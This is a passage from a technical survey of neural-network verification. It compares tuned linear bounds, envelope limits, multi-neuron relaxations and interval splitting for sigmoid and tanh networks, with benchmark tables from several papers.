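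The lines can also be optimized for different objectives. For each neuron, FROWN maximizes the lower end of the interval and minimizes the upper end, then keeps the interval fixed when it moves on to later layers. This requires a separate optimization for every neuron, so for networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Lyu and colleagues tuned neurons in groups, with a setting that trades tightness for speed.

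Luna optimizes a single objective, the sum of the bounds on the outputs. This objective still has a derivative with respect to the lines used to compute an interval, because the interval affects later lines, which affect the output bounds. LeCates and Wu considered adding a second objective that rewards narrow intervals directly, but decided against it because the two objectives can conflict and balancing them would require extra settings for each kind of network.

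Optimizing for a single output goal can widen an interval from one step to the next. Luna prevents this by keeping the higher of the new lower end and the best one found so far, and likewise the lower of the upper ends. Both values are proved, so the choice is sound. When the older value is kept, the new one has no effect on the output, so its derivative is zero and the gradient through it would not update the parameters that produced it. Luna therefore computes the derivative as if it had made no comparison, a trick known as a straight-through estimator. This derivative is deliberately wrong, which is harmless because the proof does not depend on it.

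For sigmoid and tanh, joint tuning also requires the verifier to recompute the limits on the tangent points and slopes before it builds the next set of lines. These limits depend on l and u, so they change whenever the intervals do. If an interval becomes wider, a tangent that was valid before may cut through the curve near the new end.

### How far the certified region grows

The results from here on are for the root bound, the verified bound for the whole problem before any split.

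Lyu and colleagues published the first measurements for S-shaped activations in 2019. For each input, they searched for the largest change ε at which the bound still proves that the network's answer stays the same. They averaged this certified radius over a set of inputs and compared the averages for CROWN's static lines and FROWN's tuned ones. The table lists some of their results for sigmoid networks, where ε limits the change in each input value. The first data set contains signals from electric motors, and the other two are the handwritten digits and small photographs from the earlier sections.

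| Data set | Layers × neurons | CROWN radius | FROWN radius | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor signals | 4 × 20 | 0.1019 | 0.1418 | 39% |
| Motor signals | 8 × 20 | 0.0858 | 0.1618 | 89% |
| Motor signals | 12 × 20 | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 93% |
| MNIST | 5 × 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 19% |
| MNIST | 7 × 100 | 0.0140 | 0.0168 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 2,048 | 0.0069 | 0.0082 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 × 2,048 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 38% |

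The gain tends to grow with depth, which makes sense because static lines lose more precision with each layer, leaving more for tuning to recover. On CIFAR-10, the gain was also larger for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks of the same sizes, which gained 4% at four layers and 9% at eight. One likely reason is that a sigmoid neuron often has two adjustable lines, while a ReLU neuron has only one.

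Instead of tuning the lines, Lyu and colleagues also tried giving each sigmoid neuron up to three static lines on each side and passing them all to a linear-programming solver. On the five-layer MNIST network with 100 neurons per layer, this certified a radius of 0.0177 and took 1,319 seconds per image on one CPU. FROWN certified 0.0186 in 13 seconds on the same type of CPU. On the seven-layer network, the solver had not finished an image after 10,000 seconds. Lyu and colleagues report that FROWN also certified larger radii than the solver on tanh networks.

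These gains are large, but they combine the effects of three changes. FROWN tunes the final lines, tunes the lines behind the intervals and drops self-consistency, and the comparison with CROWN does not separate these effects. The averages are also somewhat noisy. In a few cases the solver's radius was smaller than CROWN's, although the solver's extra lines should only help. Lyu and colleagues mention random differences between the selected samples as a possible cause.

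### How much the choice of method matters

By 2024 the relevant comparison was between two tuned methods. Chevalier and colleagues tested α-sig, which tunes slopes, against α-CROWN on random networks with four sigmoid layers and 5 to 1,000 neurons per layer. The task was to find the best lower bound on the sum of the outputs when each input ranges over [−1, 1]. They ran both methods for 300 steps, three times α-CROWN's default, and gave α-CROWN a target it could never prove so that it would not stop early.

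They ran two experiments with five networks of each size. In the first, the standard deviation of the random weights decreased from one network to the next, from 2.5 to 0.5. In the second, it was always 2.5. A positive number in the table means α-sig found the tighter bound. The times are averages.

| Neurons per layer | Difference, shrinking weights | Difference, large weights | α-CROWN time | α-sig time |
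|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −31.8% to +8.0% | −33.0% to +17.9% | 37.4 s | 0.10 s |
| 10 | −28.1% to +14.6% | −2.7% to +28.1% | 37.8 s | 0.11 s |
| 50 | −9.6% to +0.8% | +0.5% to +1.3% | 38.3 s | 0.17 s |
| 100 | −1.6% to +0.4% | +0.5% to +0.7% | 37.9 s | 0.40 s |
| 500 | 0.0% to +1.1% | +1.0% to +1.0% | 53.4 s | 2.65 s |
| 1,000 | +0.1% to +0.8% | +0.1% to +0.2% | 82.9 s | 9.98 s |

α-sig almost always beat α-CROWN on the wide networks, though rarely by more than 1%. On the smallest networks, either method could win by about 30%. Chevalier and colleagues attribute α-CROWN's wins to its intervals. α-sig took its intervals from plain interval arithmetic and never tightened them, a handicap they chose to show what the lines could do without good intervals. When the network is small and the weights are modest, better intervals are available, and they help more than better lines.

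The results on wide networks may be close because no choice of lines could do much there. With 1,000 neurons per layer and a standard deviation of 2.5, the absolute values of the weights into one neuron add up to about 2,000. If the neurons of the previous layer can take any value between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a pre-activation interval about 2,000 wide. On [−1,000, 1,000] no valid lower tangent to the sigmoid has a slope above about 0.001, so every available line is almost flat. A possible sign of this problem is that Chevalier and colleagues had to leave out one of α-CROWN's times because the run had stopped with an error message about pre-activation bounds being too loose. Trained networks usually have much smaller weights, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on them.

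The speedups, from 8 times on the widest networks to 360 times on the narrowest, also need careful interpretation. α-CROWN took about 38 seconds at every width from 5 to 100, although the weight matrices grew 400-fold, so most of that time must be overhead rather than arithmetic. α-sig is written in Julia and α-CROWN in Python, and α-sig also does less work in each step because its intervals stay fixed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the formula for the intercept.

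Two programs that run the same method can produce different bounds. LeCates and Wu compared Luna, a C++ version of α-CROWN published in March 2026, with auto_LiRPA, the Python library on which α-CROWN runs. They used 11 sets of benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition and ran both programs for 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.5. On CPUs, Luna's output intervals were narrower on average in five sets, equal in four and slightly wider in two. The largest difference was on a set of networks that approximate controllers, where Luna's average width was about 10% smaller (43.4 versus 48.5).

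LeCates and Wu credit design choices such as the guard on the intervals, but they did not test these choices by disabling them one at a time. The benchmarks also use ReLU networks, and Luna does not yet optimize the lines for sigmoid neurons, using CROWN's static lines instead. Even so, if implementation details can change a bound by 10%, a 1% lead for α-sig is weak evidence that its parameterization is better.

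Luna was also faster on every set. On a GPU, it averaged 13 seconds on large image classifiers, compared with 25 for auto_LiRPA. On small networks, most of the saving is startup time, which is about 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 for auto_LiRPA. For example, on a set of sentence classifiers run on a CPU, Luna averaged 0.5 seconds and auto_LiRPA averaged 5.1.

### How many more properties a verifier can prove

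A tighter bound changes the outcome only if it crosses zero, so Kern and colleagues counted how many images each method could verify. They used two trained MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, one with sigmoid and one with tanh, and checked 100 images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8/255. They compared α-CROWN with two versions of SLiR. The exact version uses the formulas for sigmoid and tanh from the previous section, and the general version replaces the curve with a piecewise linear envelope. Each method ran on four CPU cores and took 20 gradient steps for the lower bounds and 20 for the upper bounds. The table shows the number of verified images, with the total time for all images in brackets.

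| Method | Sigmoid, starting lines | Sigmoid, tuned | Tanh, starting lines | Tanh, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 27 (16 s) | 33 (3,185 s) | 10 (19 s) | 20 (3,579 s) |
| SLiR, general | 29 (257 s) | 31 (5,942 s) | 16 (541 s) | 21 (11,364 s) |
| SLiR, exact | 29 (205 s) | 33 (4,966 s) | 16 (201 s) | 21 (4,953 s) |

Tuning the lines let α-CROWN verify six more sigmoid images and twice as many tanh images, but it took almost 200 times as long. That is about 530 seconds for each extra sigmoid image and 360 for each extra tanh image. A GPU would lower these times, but tuning is so much slower that it makes sense to try the starting lines first and tune only if they fail.

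The tanh results also show that tuning helps more when the starting lines are worse. α-CROWN's starting lines for tanh are loose, as the earlier comparison of areas suggested, and verified only 10 images, while SLiR's verified 16. After tuning, α-CROWN verified 20 and SLiR 21. Gradient ascent made up for most of the difference in starting lines, so α-CROWN's gain of ten images, compared with five for SLiR, overstates what tuning adds to well-chosen static lines. The sigmoid networks followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with α-CROWN and the exact version of SLiR both verifying 33 images after tuning.

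After tuning, SLiR's general version verified two fewer images on the sigmoid network, and it took longer on both networks. Its envelope is slightly looser than the curve, and each step must check every segment of the envelope that lies in the interval. An exact formula is therefore worth using where one exists. Kern and colleagues also trained a network of the same size with ELU, which is linear for positive inputs and exponential for negative ones. SLiR verified 62 images on it before tuning and 64 after.

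The same paper covers GELU and Swish, two activations common in recent networks. Swish is x·σ(x), and GELU is x times the cumulative normal distribution. Both dip slightly below zero before they rise, so they are not S-shaped. Kern and colleagues tested them on convolutional networks, again with 100 images per network. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of images for which a search found no counterexample, which is the most that any verifier could prove.

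| Network | α-CROWN, start → tuned | SLiR, start → tuned | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GELU | 64 → 70 | 72 → 75 | 92 |
| MNIST, Swish | 34 → 47 | 76 → 76 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 11 → 14 | 20 → 21 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 2 → 5 | 23 → 23 | 61 |

In every row, SLiR's starting lines verified more images than α-CROWN's tuned ones. α-CROWN has hand-made lines for GELU, but when it has none for a function, it breaks the function into elementary operations and bounds each separately. This loses tightness that later tuning can't fully restore. For Swish on MNIST, tuning let α-CROWN verify 13 more images but didn't increase SLiR's count.

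Tuning also added little to the paper's headline result, up to 7.8 times as many verified properties as earlier methods. That figure comes from a network with the activation x·tanh(x), on which SLiR verified 86 images and the best earlier method verified 11. SLiR had verified 81 of the 86 before tuning any lines for the output. SOL, an older method that computes one nearly optimal static pair of lines for each neuron, did about as well as tuned SLiR on two other networks. It verified 24 images on the CIFAR-10 Swish network, where SLiR verified 23 after tuning, and 73 on the MNIST GELU network, where SLiR verified 75.

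The gains on CIFAR-10 may be small because the pre-activation intervals were narrower. Kern and colleagues suggest that the intervals were wider on MNIST, which leaves a larger range of slopes to choose from. When an interval is narrow, all the valid lines are close to one another, so tuning them can't change the bounds much.

The limits on SLiR's slopes also add to the running time. With wider limits that need no envelope, the total time on the MNIST GELU network fell from 5,095 to 3,389 seconds, but one fewer image was verified. On the Swish network, the time fell from 5,259 to 3,819 seconds and the number of verified images did not change. The wider limits could be a reasonable choice for these two networks when time is short, but not for the LogLog network.

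## The best bound that any choice of lines can give

For fixed pre-activation intervals, no choice of lines gives a higher bound than replacing each activation with its convex and concave envelopes. This envelope bound can lie below the true minimum of h because it relaxes each neuron separately. When the envelope bound is negative and the true minimum is positive, gradient ascent on the lines cannot prove the property, and the verifier has to change something else, for example by splitting an interval.

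### The ceiling for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer, so that h(x) is a constant c plus a sum of terms w_j·σ(z_j). Let e_j be the convex envelope of σ over neuron j's interval if w_j is positive, and the concave envelope if w_j is negative. Replacing each activation with e_j gives

G(x) = c + Σ w_j·e_j(z_j),

and the envelope bound E is the minimum of G over the box. G is convex, because a positive multiple of a convex function and a negative multiple of a concave function are both convex.

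No choice of lines can give a bound above E. A valid lower line is a convex function that lies on or below the activation. The convex envelope is the highest such function, so the line lies on or below the envelope. Likewise, a valid upper line lies on or above the concave envelope. Each term of the linear bound is therefore at most the matching term of G for every x, so the minimum of the linear bound is at most E.

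Some choice of lines does reach E. Salman and colleagues prove that the convex envelope at any point is the supremum of the valid lower lines there, and the concave envelope the infimum of the valid upper lines. Let L(x, m) be the linear bound at input x when the lines have slopes m and the best intercepts for those slopes. Then G(x) is the maximum of L(x, m) over m, and

E = min over x of [ max over m of L(x, m) ].

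Tuning reverses the order by choosing the slopes m that maximize the minimum of L over x. In general, this order can give a smaller value, but the two values are equal here by Sion's minimax theorem, because L is linear in x and concave in m, and x and m each range over a closed, bounded convex set.

Let x* be an input that minimizes G. For sigmoid and tanh, whose envelopes have no corners, the best line for neuron j is the tangent to e_j at the value z_j takes at x*. With these lines, the linear bound has the same value and gradient as G at x*. Since G is convex and x* minimizes it over the box, x* also minimizes the linear bound, so the bound's minimum is E. In the example from the first section, x* is about (−0.86, −1), where z2 = 1.07. This tangent point gave the best bound, 0.0037, which equals E. The true minimum is slightly higher, at 0.0039.

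### Deeper networks and the role of the intervals

For deeper networks, Salman and colleagues write the envelope bound as one minimization over all the values in the network. The variables are the input x and every neuron's pre-activation z and activation a, with these constraints:

- x lies in the box.
- Each z follows exactly from the previous layer's activations through the weights.
- Each a lies between the two envelopes at its z.
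- Each z lies in its interval [l, u].

E again denotes the smallest output under these constraints. It is a valid bound because the values the real network computes satisfy all four.

No choice of lines can give a bound above E, whatever the network's depth. For any set of values that satisfies the constraints, each step of the backward substitution keeps the coefficient of a but replaces a with the value of a line at z. This can't increase the sum, because a lies between the envelopes and z lies in the interval where the line is valid. The final linear function of x is therefore at most the output for those values, and so is its minimum over the box.

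Lagrangian duality shows when lines can reach E. The Lagrangian dual of a minimization moves the constraints into the objective, each weighted by a multiplier, and maximizes the resulting lower bound over the multipliers. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual reaches E if the bounding functions have a finite Lipschitz constant (a limit on their steepness) over the intervals. They also show that starting from the exact curves instead of the envelopes gives the same dual bound if no two activations in a layer share a pre-activation. Sigmoid and tanh meet both conditions. For them, the dual is bound propagation written in different variables, with the multiplier of each pre-activation equal to the neuron's coefficient times the slope of its line. Lines with unrestricted slopes can therefore reach E, unless the best multipliers include a nonzero one for a neuron whose coefficient is zero.

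The slopes have to be unrestricted because of the interval constraints. For example, FROWN and SLiR exclude the flat lower line at height σ(l) because the tangent at l is higher everywhere inside the interval. But the flat line is higher below l, and in a deep network the substitution can give z a value below l. Restricting the slopes doesn't loosen the bound with one hidden layer, where z always stays in its interval, but with more layers it can keep the search from reaching E.

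### When a linear-programming solver adds nothing

Suppose the verifier replaces the two envelopes of each neuron with one given lower line and one given upper line. The minimization becomes a linear program, and a solver can find its exact optimum. Theorem 1 of Lyu and colleagues states that CROWN's bound already equals this optimum under three conditions:

- The linear program bounds each activation by exactly one line on each side.
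- It uses the same lines as CROWN.
- Both methods are self-consistent, with the same lines for a neuron in every run.

The reason is the interval constraints. Without them, the solver can put every activation on its lower or upper line, whichever makes the output smaller, as bound propagation does. If the intervals come from the same lines, any values that satisfy the line constraints also lie in the intervals, so the interval constraints change nothing. If the intervals come from other lines, they can exclude the values that bound propagation relies on, and the solver's bound can be higher. Lyu and colleagues observed such differences when they dropped self-consistency. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) describes bound propagation as evaluating the dual at a suboptimal point. That description fits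 the general case, but Theorem 1 identifies a case in which the point is optimal.

The theorem applies to given lines and does not cover the choice among them. A solver that receives several lines per side approximates the envelopes more closely and can give a better bound than any one of those lines. But the sigmoid envelopes are partly curved, so a few fixed lines don't reproduce them. In the motor-signal experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the solver with up to three lines per side certified almost the same radius as FROWN on the eight-layer sigmoid network (0.1626 versus 0.1618), but a much smaller one on the twelve-layer network (0.1081 versus 0.1510). FROWN could certify the larger radius there without exceeding the limit set by the envelopes, because the solver used a looser relaxation than the envelopes.

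### What relaxing neurons separately loses

The minimum of a function over a box equals the minimum of its convex envelope over that box. A verifier that could compute the convex envelope of the whole sum h(x) would therefore get an exact bound. G instead adds up the envelopes of the separate terms, and the result can be lower than the envelope of h.

The loss comes from neurons that share inputs. If every neuron depended on its own pixels, each term could reach its minimum independently, and E would be exact. When two neurons share a pixel, the relaxation can combine a low value of one with a high value of the other, even if no single image produces both. Xu and colleagues give a minimal ReLU example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1]. Its output is always 0, but at x = 0 the envelopes allow 0 for the first term and 1/2 for the second, so E is −1/2. Two identical sigmoid neurons loosen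 the bound in the same way.

Depth adds to the loss because, as Salman and colleagues point out, the intervals also treat the neurons of a layer individually.

### Better intervals raise the ceiling

The ceiling E applies to one fixed set of intervals, so tuning the lines used to compute those intervals can raise it. Xu and colleagues showed this on a ReLU network. They first computed intervals with untuned lines and solved the linear program for those intervals exactly, which gave a much better bound than the untuned lines. They then tuned all the lines together for 200 steps, and bound propagation quickly gave a better bound than the solver had. A linear programming solver can't tune the intervals too, because the problem is no longer linear when the intervals are variables.

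The result is consistent with the ceiling because the solver used the old intervals. When Xu and colleagues gave it the tuned intervals, its bound was slightly tighter than the tuned bound. The example uses ReLU, but the reasoning also applies to sigmoid and tanh, because their envelopes also tighten as the intervals shrink.

Joint tuning also has a limit, though a higher one. It is the bound found by solving the envelope problem exactly for both ends of every interval, layer by layer, and then for the output. The first hidden layer's intervals are exact with either method. In each later layer, tuned lines can't give a narrower interval than the envelope problem does, because they start from intervals that are at least as wide. The same holds for the output, so no tuning of lines anywhere in the network can exceed this limit.

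Salman and colleagues computed the higher ceiling for ReLU networks, using more than 22 CPU-years on a 1,000-node cluster. The table shows their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each percentage is an upper bound on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some allowed change. The exact solver had an hour per image and did not always finish on the first two networks, so the table gives a range for them.

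| Training | ε | Static lines | Envelope ceiling | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 75.9% | 65.7% | 20.4% to 48.7% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 71.3% | 61.6% | 16.3% to 34.4% |
| For easy verification | 0.1 | 18.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On the normally trained network, the exact solver proved 51.3% of the images robust, while no choice of lines could prove more than 34.3%. At least 17% of the images are therefore robust but can't be verified by tuning the lines. That share is at least 27% for the network trained on adversarial examples and only about 3% for the one trained for easy verification, so the need for something besides better lines depends heavily on how the network was trained. The experiments cover only ReLU, so they don't show how large the gap is for sigmoid or tanh.

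### How close gradient ascent gets

Reaching the ceiling also requires finding the best lines. With fixed intervals, this search is easier than it looks. The verified bound is not concave in the slopes of a deep network, but it is concave in the multipliers. Write μ = ν·m for a neuron with coefficient ν and slope m. Its intercept adds

min over z in [l, u] of [ ν·σ(z) − μ·z ]

to the verified bound. This is a minimum of linear functions of ν and μ, so it is concave in both, and the coefficients of the previous layer are linear in μ.

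As long as no coefficient is zero, small changes in the slopes correspond to small changes in the multipliers and vice versa, so a local maximum over unrestricted slopes is also a local maximum of a concave function, and therefore a global one. Gradient ascent can still get stuck where a coefficient is zero. If the verifier limits the slopes, a local maximum may be the best only among choices that leave the signs of all coefficients unchanged. Tuning the intervals as well removes the guarantee, because it changes the range [l, u] in the formula.

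Chevalier and colleagues kept their intervals fixed, which may be why their runs levelled off so smoothly. They also cite a 2020 result by Bunel and others that spurious local minima are very rare in a related class of problems.

The ReLU experiments of Lyu and colleagues show how much of the possible improvement gradient ascent can miss when the intervals change. For ReLU, two lower lines and one upper line are enough to form the envelopes exactly, so their linear-programming method computes the higher ceiling. On six networks where both methods finished and ε limited the change in each input value, linear programming increased CROWN's certified radius by 7% to 37%. FROWN achieved 63% to 91% of that gain, depending on the network. The results don't show whether FROWN missed the rest because of local maxima or because it stopped early.

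Noise in the averages affects this comparison too. With a different limit on the input changes, FROWN once did better than linear programming on a ReLU network, which would be impossible if both had solved the same problems exactly. No such measurement exists for sigmoid and tanh, because the solver's three lines per side are looser than the envelopes.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can also get a tighter bound than any choice of lines can give by restoring some of the dependence between neurons. It adds an inequality that relates several activations and holds for every input in the box, but not for all the values that the separate envelopes allow. In the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with activations a₁ and a₂, adding a₂ − a₁ ≤ 0 raises the lower bound from −1/2 to the exact value, 0.

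PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) computes such inequalities for groups of neurons. Ferrari et al. (2022) showed how to use them in bound propagation in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. If g ≤ 0 is a joint constraint, then h ≥ h + γ·g for any γ ≥ 0, so the verifier can bound the right-hand side instead and tune γ by gradient ascent along with the lines. Ferrari et al. say the method also applies to sigmoid and tanh, but they present it for ReLU.

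Tighter relaxations of single neurons can also beat the ceiling. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, instead of treating that sum as a single number z. The fast version of its method beat the best result possible for any method limited by the ceiling. This relaxation is specific to ReLU.

The main drawback of joint constraints is the computation they require. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) use inequalities that give each neuron in a group a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. A group of two neurons has 4 useful combinations of coefficients, a group of three has 20 and a group of four has 72. They therefore select only two or three neurons, using a score adapted from a rule for choosing which neuron to split.

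They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that also splits, and replaced only the first round of bounding. The table compares the method with DeepPoly's static lines and with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. It lists how many queries Marabou solved with a limit of 235 minutes per query, and the average time per solved query in brackets.

| Activations | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
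|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
| Piecewise linear, four networks | 272 | 174 (866 s) | 245 (752 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |

Adding constraints for nearly all neurons was enough to solve every query on the softmax network, but it took over 100 times as long as adding them selectively. On the piecewise-linear networks, it was so slow that Marabou solved fewer queries than with DeepPoly alone.

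The nine extra queries on the sigmoid network are weak evidence that the joint constraints help, because all 36 queries concern the same MNIST image. The joint constraints may also account for only part of the gain, since the selective method tunes some of its lines and tightens the intervals with a linear-programming solver, while DeepPoly does neither.

The method also uses splitting. To compute the constant in each inequality, Shmuel and Katz split the selected neurons, bound the inequality for every combination of parts, and keep the weakest result. The verifier then continues with one tighter problem instead of several subproblems.

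## What splitting an interval changes

Splitting can raise the verified bound past the envelope ceiling, as can relaxing several neurons together. A split at p creates two subproblems, one with z ≤ p and the other with z ≥ p, where z is one neuron's input. The added condition can improve the bound in three ways. The neuron's own interval gets shorter, so its lines can follow the curve more closely. The condition also rules out some network inputs, so the bound no longer has to cover them. With fewer inputs left, the intervals of other neurons may shrink too. Shortening the neuron's own interval takes almost no extra computation, but the other two effects need extra steps in the bound propagation.

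### How fast the lines close in

Take a part [a, b] of width w = b − a, an activation f and its chord c. The error e(z) = f(z) − c(z) is zero at both ends. Fix a point z between them, and choose the number K so that

φ(t) = e(t) − K(t − a)(t − b)

is zero at t = z as well. Now φ has three zeros, so by Rolle's theorem its slope is zero at two points between them, and its second derivative is zero at some point ξ between those two. The chord is straight and has no second derivative, so f''(ξ) = 2K. Substituting this K back gives

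f(z) − c(z) = −½ f''(ξ)(z − a)(b − z).

The product (z − a)(b − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4. The chord error is therefore at most

w² · max|f''| / 8.

The tangent at the midpoint m has the same error limit as the chord. It misses the curve by at most ½ max|f''|(z − m)². The chord's bound has (z − a)(b − z) in place of (z − m)², and these two terms add up to w²/4 at every z. So if the curvature has one sign on the part, the gap between the chord and the midpoint tangent is at most w² · max|f''|/8.

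With s = σ(z), the sigmoid's second derivative is σ''(z) = s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). Its largest absolute value is 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096, at z ≈ ±1.32. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, the second derivative of tanh is 8σ''(2z), and its largest absolute value is about 0.770. The error is therefore at most 0.012·w² for sigmoid and 0.096·w² for tanh.

Halving an interval divides this limit by four but never brings it to zero. The sigmoid's chord is off by up to 0.041 on [0, 2], 0.007 on [0, 1] and 0.012 on [1, 2].

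The fourfold rule fails for very wide intervals. On [0, 10] the formula gives an error bound of 1.2, which is uninformative because the function stays between 0 and 1. The actual chord error is 0.30. After a split at 5, it is still 0.18 on the left part, where nearly all the bending is, and only 0.003 on the right part.

The fourfold reduction also fails for the first split of an interval that straddles 0. Shi and colleagues measure the tightness of a split by the total area between the lower and upper lines over both parts. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], the smallest possible area without a split is 0.218. Splitting at 0 reduces it by about a quarter, to 0.163. Splitting again at −1 and 1 reduces it by more than three quarters, to 0.037. The first split mainly separates the convex part from the concave part, and the fourfold reductions begin with the next splits.

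A shorter interval does not guarantee a better bound if a static rule picks the new lines. In the first section's example, the upper line for z2 was the midpoint tangent on [0, 2], and the verified bound was −0.0023. Suppose the verifier splits z2 at 1.9. In the subproblem z2 ≤ 1.9, the midpoint rule moves the tangent point from 1 to 0.95, and the bound falls to −0.0058, even if the verifier makes full use of the condition z2 ≤ 1.9. The old tangent would have given a better bound, and it is still valid because a line that bounds the curve on an interval also bounds it on every part of that interval.

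De Palma and colleagues say that a subproblem's bound is guaranteed to be at least as tight as its parent's. With curved activations and static rules, a verifier can ensure this by keeping the parent's lines as candidates. It can also keep the slopes and recompute only the intercepts, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) prove never loosens an enclosure in *Closing the Loop*. They work with the dynamics of systems under neural control, but the reason is general. The intercept of a lower line is a minimum over the interval, which cannot decrease when the interval shrinks.

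### Split multipliers

Splitting an interval also excludes some inputs from each subproblem, which the new lines alone do not take into account. Bound propagation ends with a linear function A·x + c and minimizes it over the input box. In a subproblem, the remaining inputs no longer form a box, because a condition such as z ≥ p, where z is a weighted sum of pixels, cuts the box at a slant. If the verifier ignores the cut, the bound is still valid, but the minimum may lie at an input that belongs to the other subproblem.

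Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem for ReLU networks with split multipliers. In the subproblem z ≥ p, the product β(z − p) is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so subtracting it from h gives a lower bound on h. In the subproblem z ≤ p, the same holds for adding it:

z ≥ p: h ≥ h − β(z − p),

z ≤ p: h ≥ h + β(z − p).

The verifier then bounds the right-hand side instead of h, which takes one extra addition per split neuron. When the backward pass reaches z, it subtracts β from the coefficient of z and adds βp to the constant, or does the reverse for z ≤ p. For ReLU, p is always 0, so the βp term disappears, but sigmoid and tanh need it whenever p is not 0. A term of the same form appears in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), whose more general method accepts any linear constraint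 on the network's neurons.

A small case shows what the multiplier does. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and let the verifier split a neuron with input x1 − x2 at 0. Suppose that in the subproblem x1 − x2 ≥ 0, bound propagation arrives at

h ≥ x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.

Over the whole square, the minimum is −0.5, at the corner (−1, 1). But x1 − x2 is −2 there, so that corner is not part of the subproblem. With a multiplier the bound becomes

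h ≥ (1 − β)·x1 + (β − 0.5)·x2 + 1,

and its minimum over the square is 1 − |1 − β| − |β − 0.5|. Any β from 0.5 to 1 raises this to 0.5, which is the exact minimum of the original linear function over the remaining triangle.

Any multipliers β ≥ 0 give a valid bound, and β = 0 gives the same bound as plain CROWN. A verifier can therefore tune the multipliers and the lines together by gradient ascent, resetting any negative multiplier to 0. Wang and colleagues ran 20 steps of the Adam optimizer. With the lines fixed, the bound is concave in the multipliers, so any local maximum over them is also global. Wang and colleagues also proved that for ReLU networks with fixed intervals, the best lines and multipliers together give the same bound as a linear-programming solver that includes the split conditions.

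The multipliers also help the verifier rule out subproblems whose conditions contradict one another, which can arise after several splits. If one condition is x ≥ 1 and another is −x ≥ 1, giving both the same multiplier β cancels x and adds 2β to the bound. The bound then grows without limit as β increases, so it passes zero and the verifier drops the subproblem. Gradient ascent may stop before that point, which wastes time but does not make the proof wrong.

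Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the multipliers on three small ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, with 100 properties each. On one network, tuning the multipliers as well as the lines reduced the average number of branches from 233,000 to 133,000 and the average time from 234 to 140 seconds. Tuning the multipliers mattered more than tuning the lines, but this may not hold for sigmoid or tanh, whose neurons still have lines to tune after a split.

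### The intervals of other neurons

The split neuron's new interval follows directly from the condition. Other intervals shrink only if the verifier recomputes them with the condition included. As with joint tuning, this takes much more work than computing a new output bound. De Palma and colleagues warn that computing the intervals can easily become the bottleneck.

Wang and colleagues therefore compute the intervals once, before the first split, and then update only those of the split neurons. This gives looser bounds but lets them explore many more subproblems, and they report that it works better overall for most of their models. Shi and colleagues do the same for curved activations. Tightening the intervals after each split can also make sense, since tighter bounds mean fewer splits, and Shmuel and Katz describe it as a way to limit the growth of the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025)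 aims for a compromise with a lightweight method that uses linear constraints to tighten the intervals during branch and bound.

Even a full recomputation can miss some of the effect. In Wang and colleagues' formula, a neuron's interval takes account only of splits in earlier layers. But neurons in the same layer can share inputs. Let z1 = x and z2 = −x for x in [−2, 2], and take the subproblem z1 ≥ 0. Clearly z2 cannot be above 0, yet the formula leaves its interval at [−2, 2]. A verifier can correct this with another multiplier. For any β ≥ 0,

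z2 = −x ≤ −x + βx,

and β = 1 turns the right-hand side into 0.

### Two neurons in full

These two neurons are enough to compare tuning with splitting. Let

h(x) = σ(z1) + σ(z2), with z1 = x, z2 = −x and x in [−2, 2].

Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), h is 1 for every x. But the verifier bounds the two neurons separately, each over [−2, 2]. Both terms have positive coefficients, so the lower bound on h depends only on the neurons' lower lines.

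DeepPoly's lower line has the slope σ'(2) = 0.1050 and passes through the left end point, so it is 0.3292 + 0.1050·z. Adding the lines for both neurons cancels x and gives a verified bound of 0.658.

Tuning gives a much better bound. The lower line may be tangent at any point from −2 to d_L ≈ −0.917. The tangent at d_L is 0.4727 + 0.2041·z, and using it for both neurons gives a bound of 0.945. No other lines can improve on this, because the bound is a minimum over all x and so is at most the sum of the two lines at x = 0. Both neurons have input 0 there, and the highest valid lower line at 0 is the tangent at d_L, with a height of 0.4727, so the sum is at most 0.945. This is the envelope ceiling, so more gradient steps will not reduce the remaining error of 0.055.

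We now split z1 at 0 and recompute both intervals. For x ≥ 0, z1 lies in [0, 2] and z2 in [−2, 0]. The best lower line for z1 is the chord, 0.5 + 0.1904·z1. Any tangent is a valid lower line for z2, and the best one has the same slope as the chord, so that x cancels when the two lines are added. This tangent touches the curve at z2 = −1.068 and is 0.4591 + 0.1904·z2. The sum gives a lower bound of 0.959. The subproblem x ≤ 0 is the mirror image and gives the same bound.

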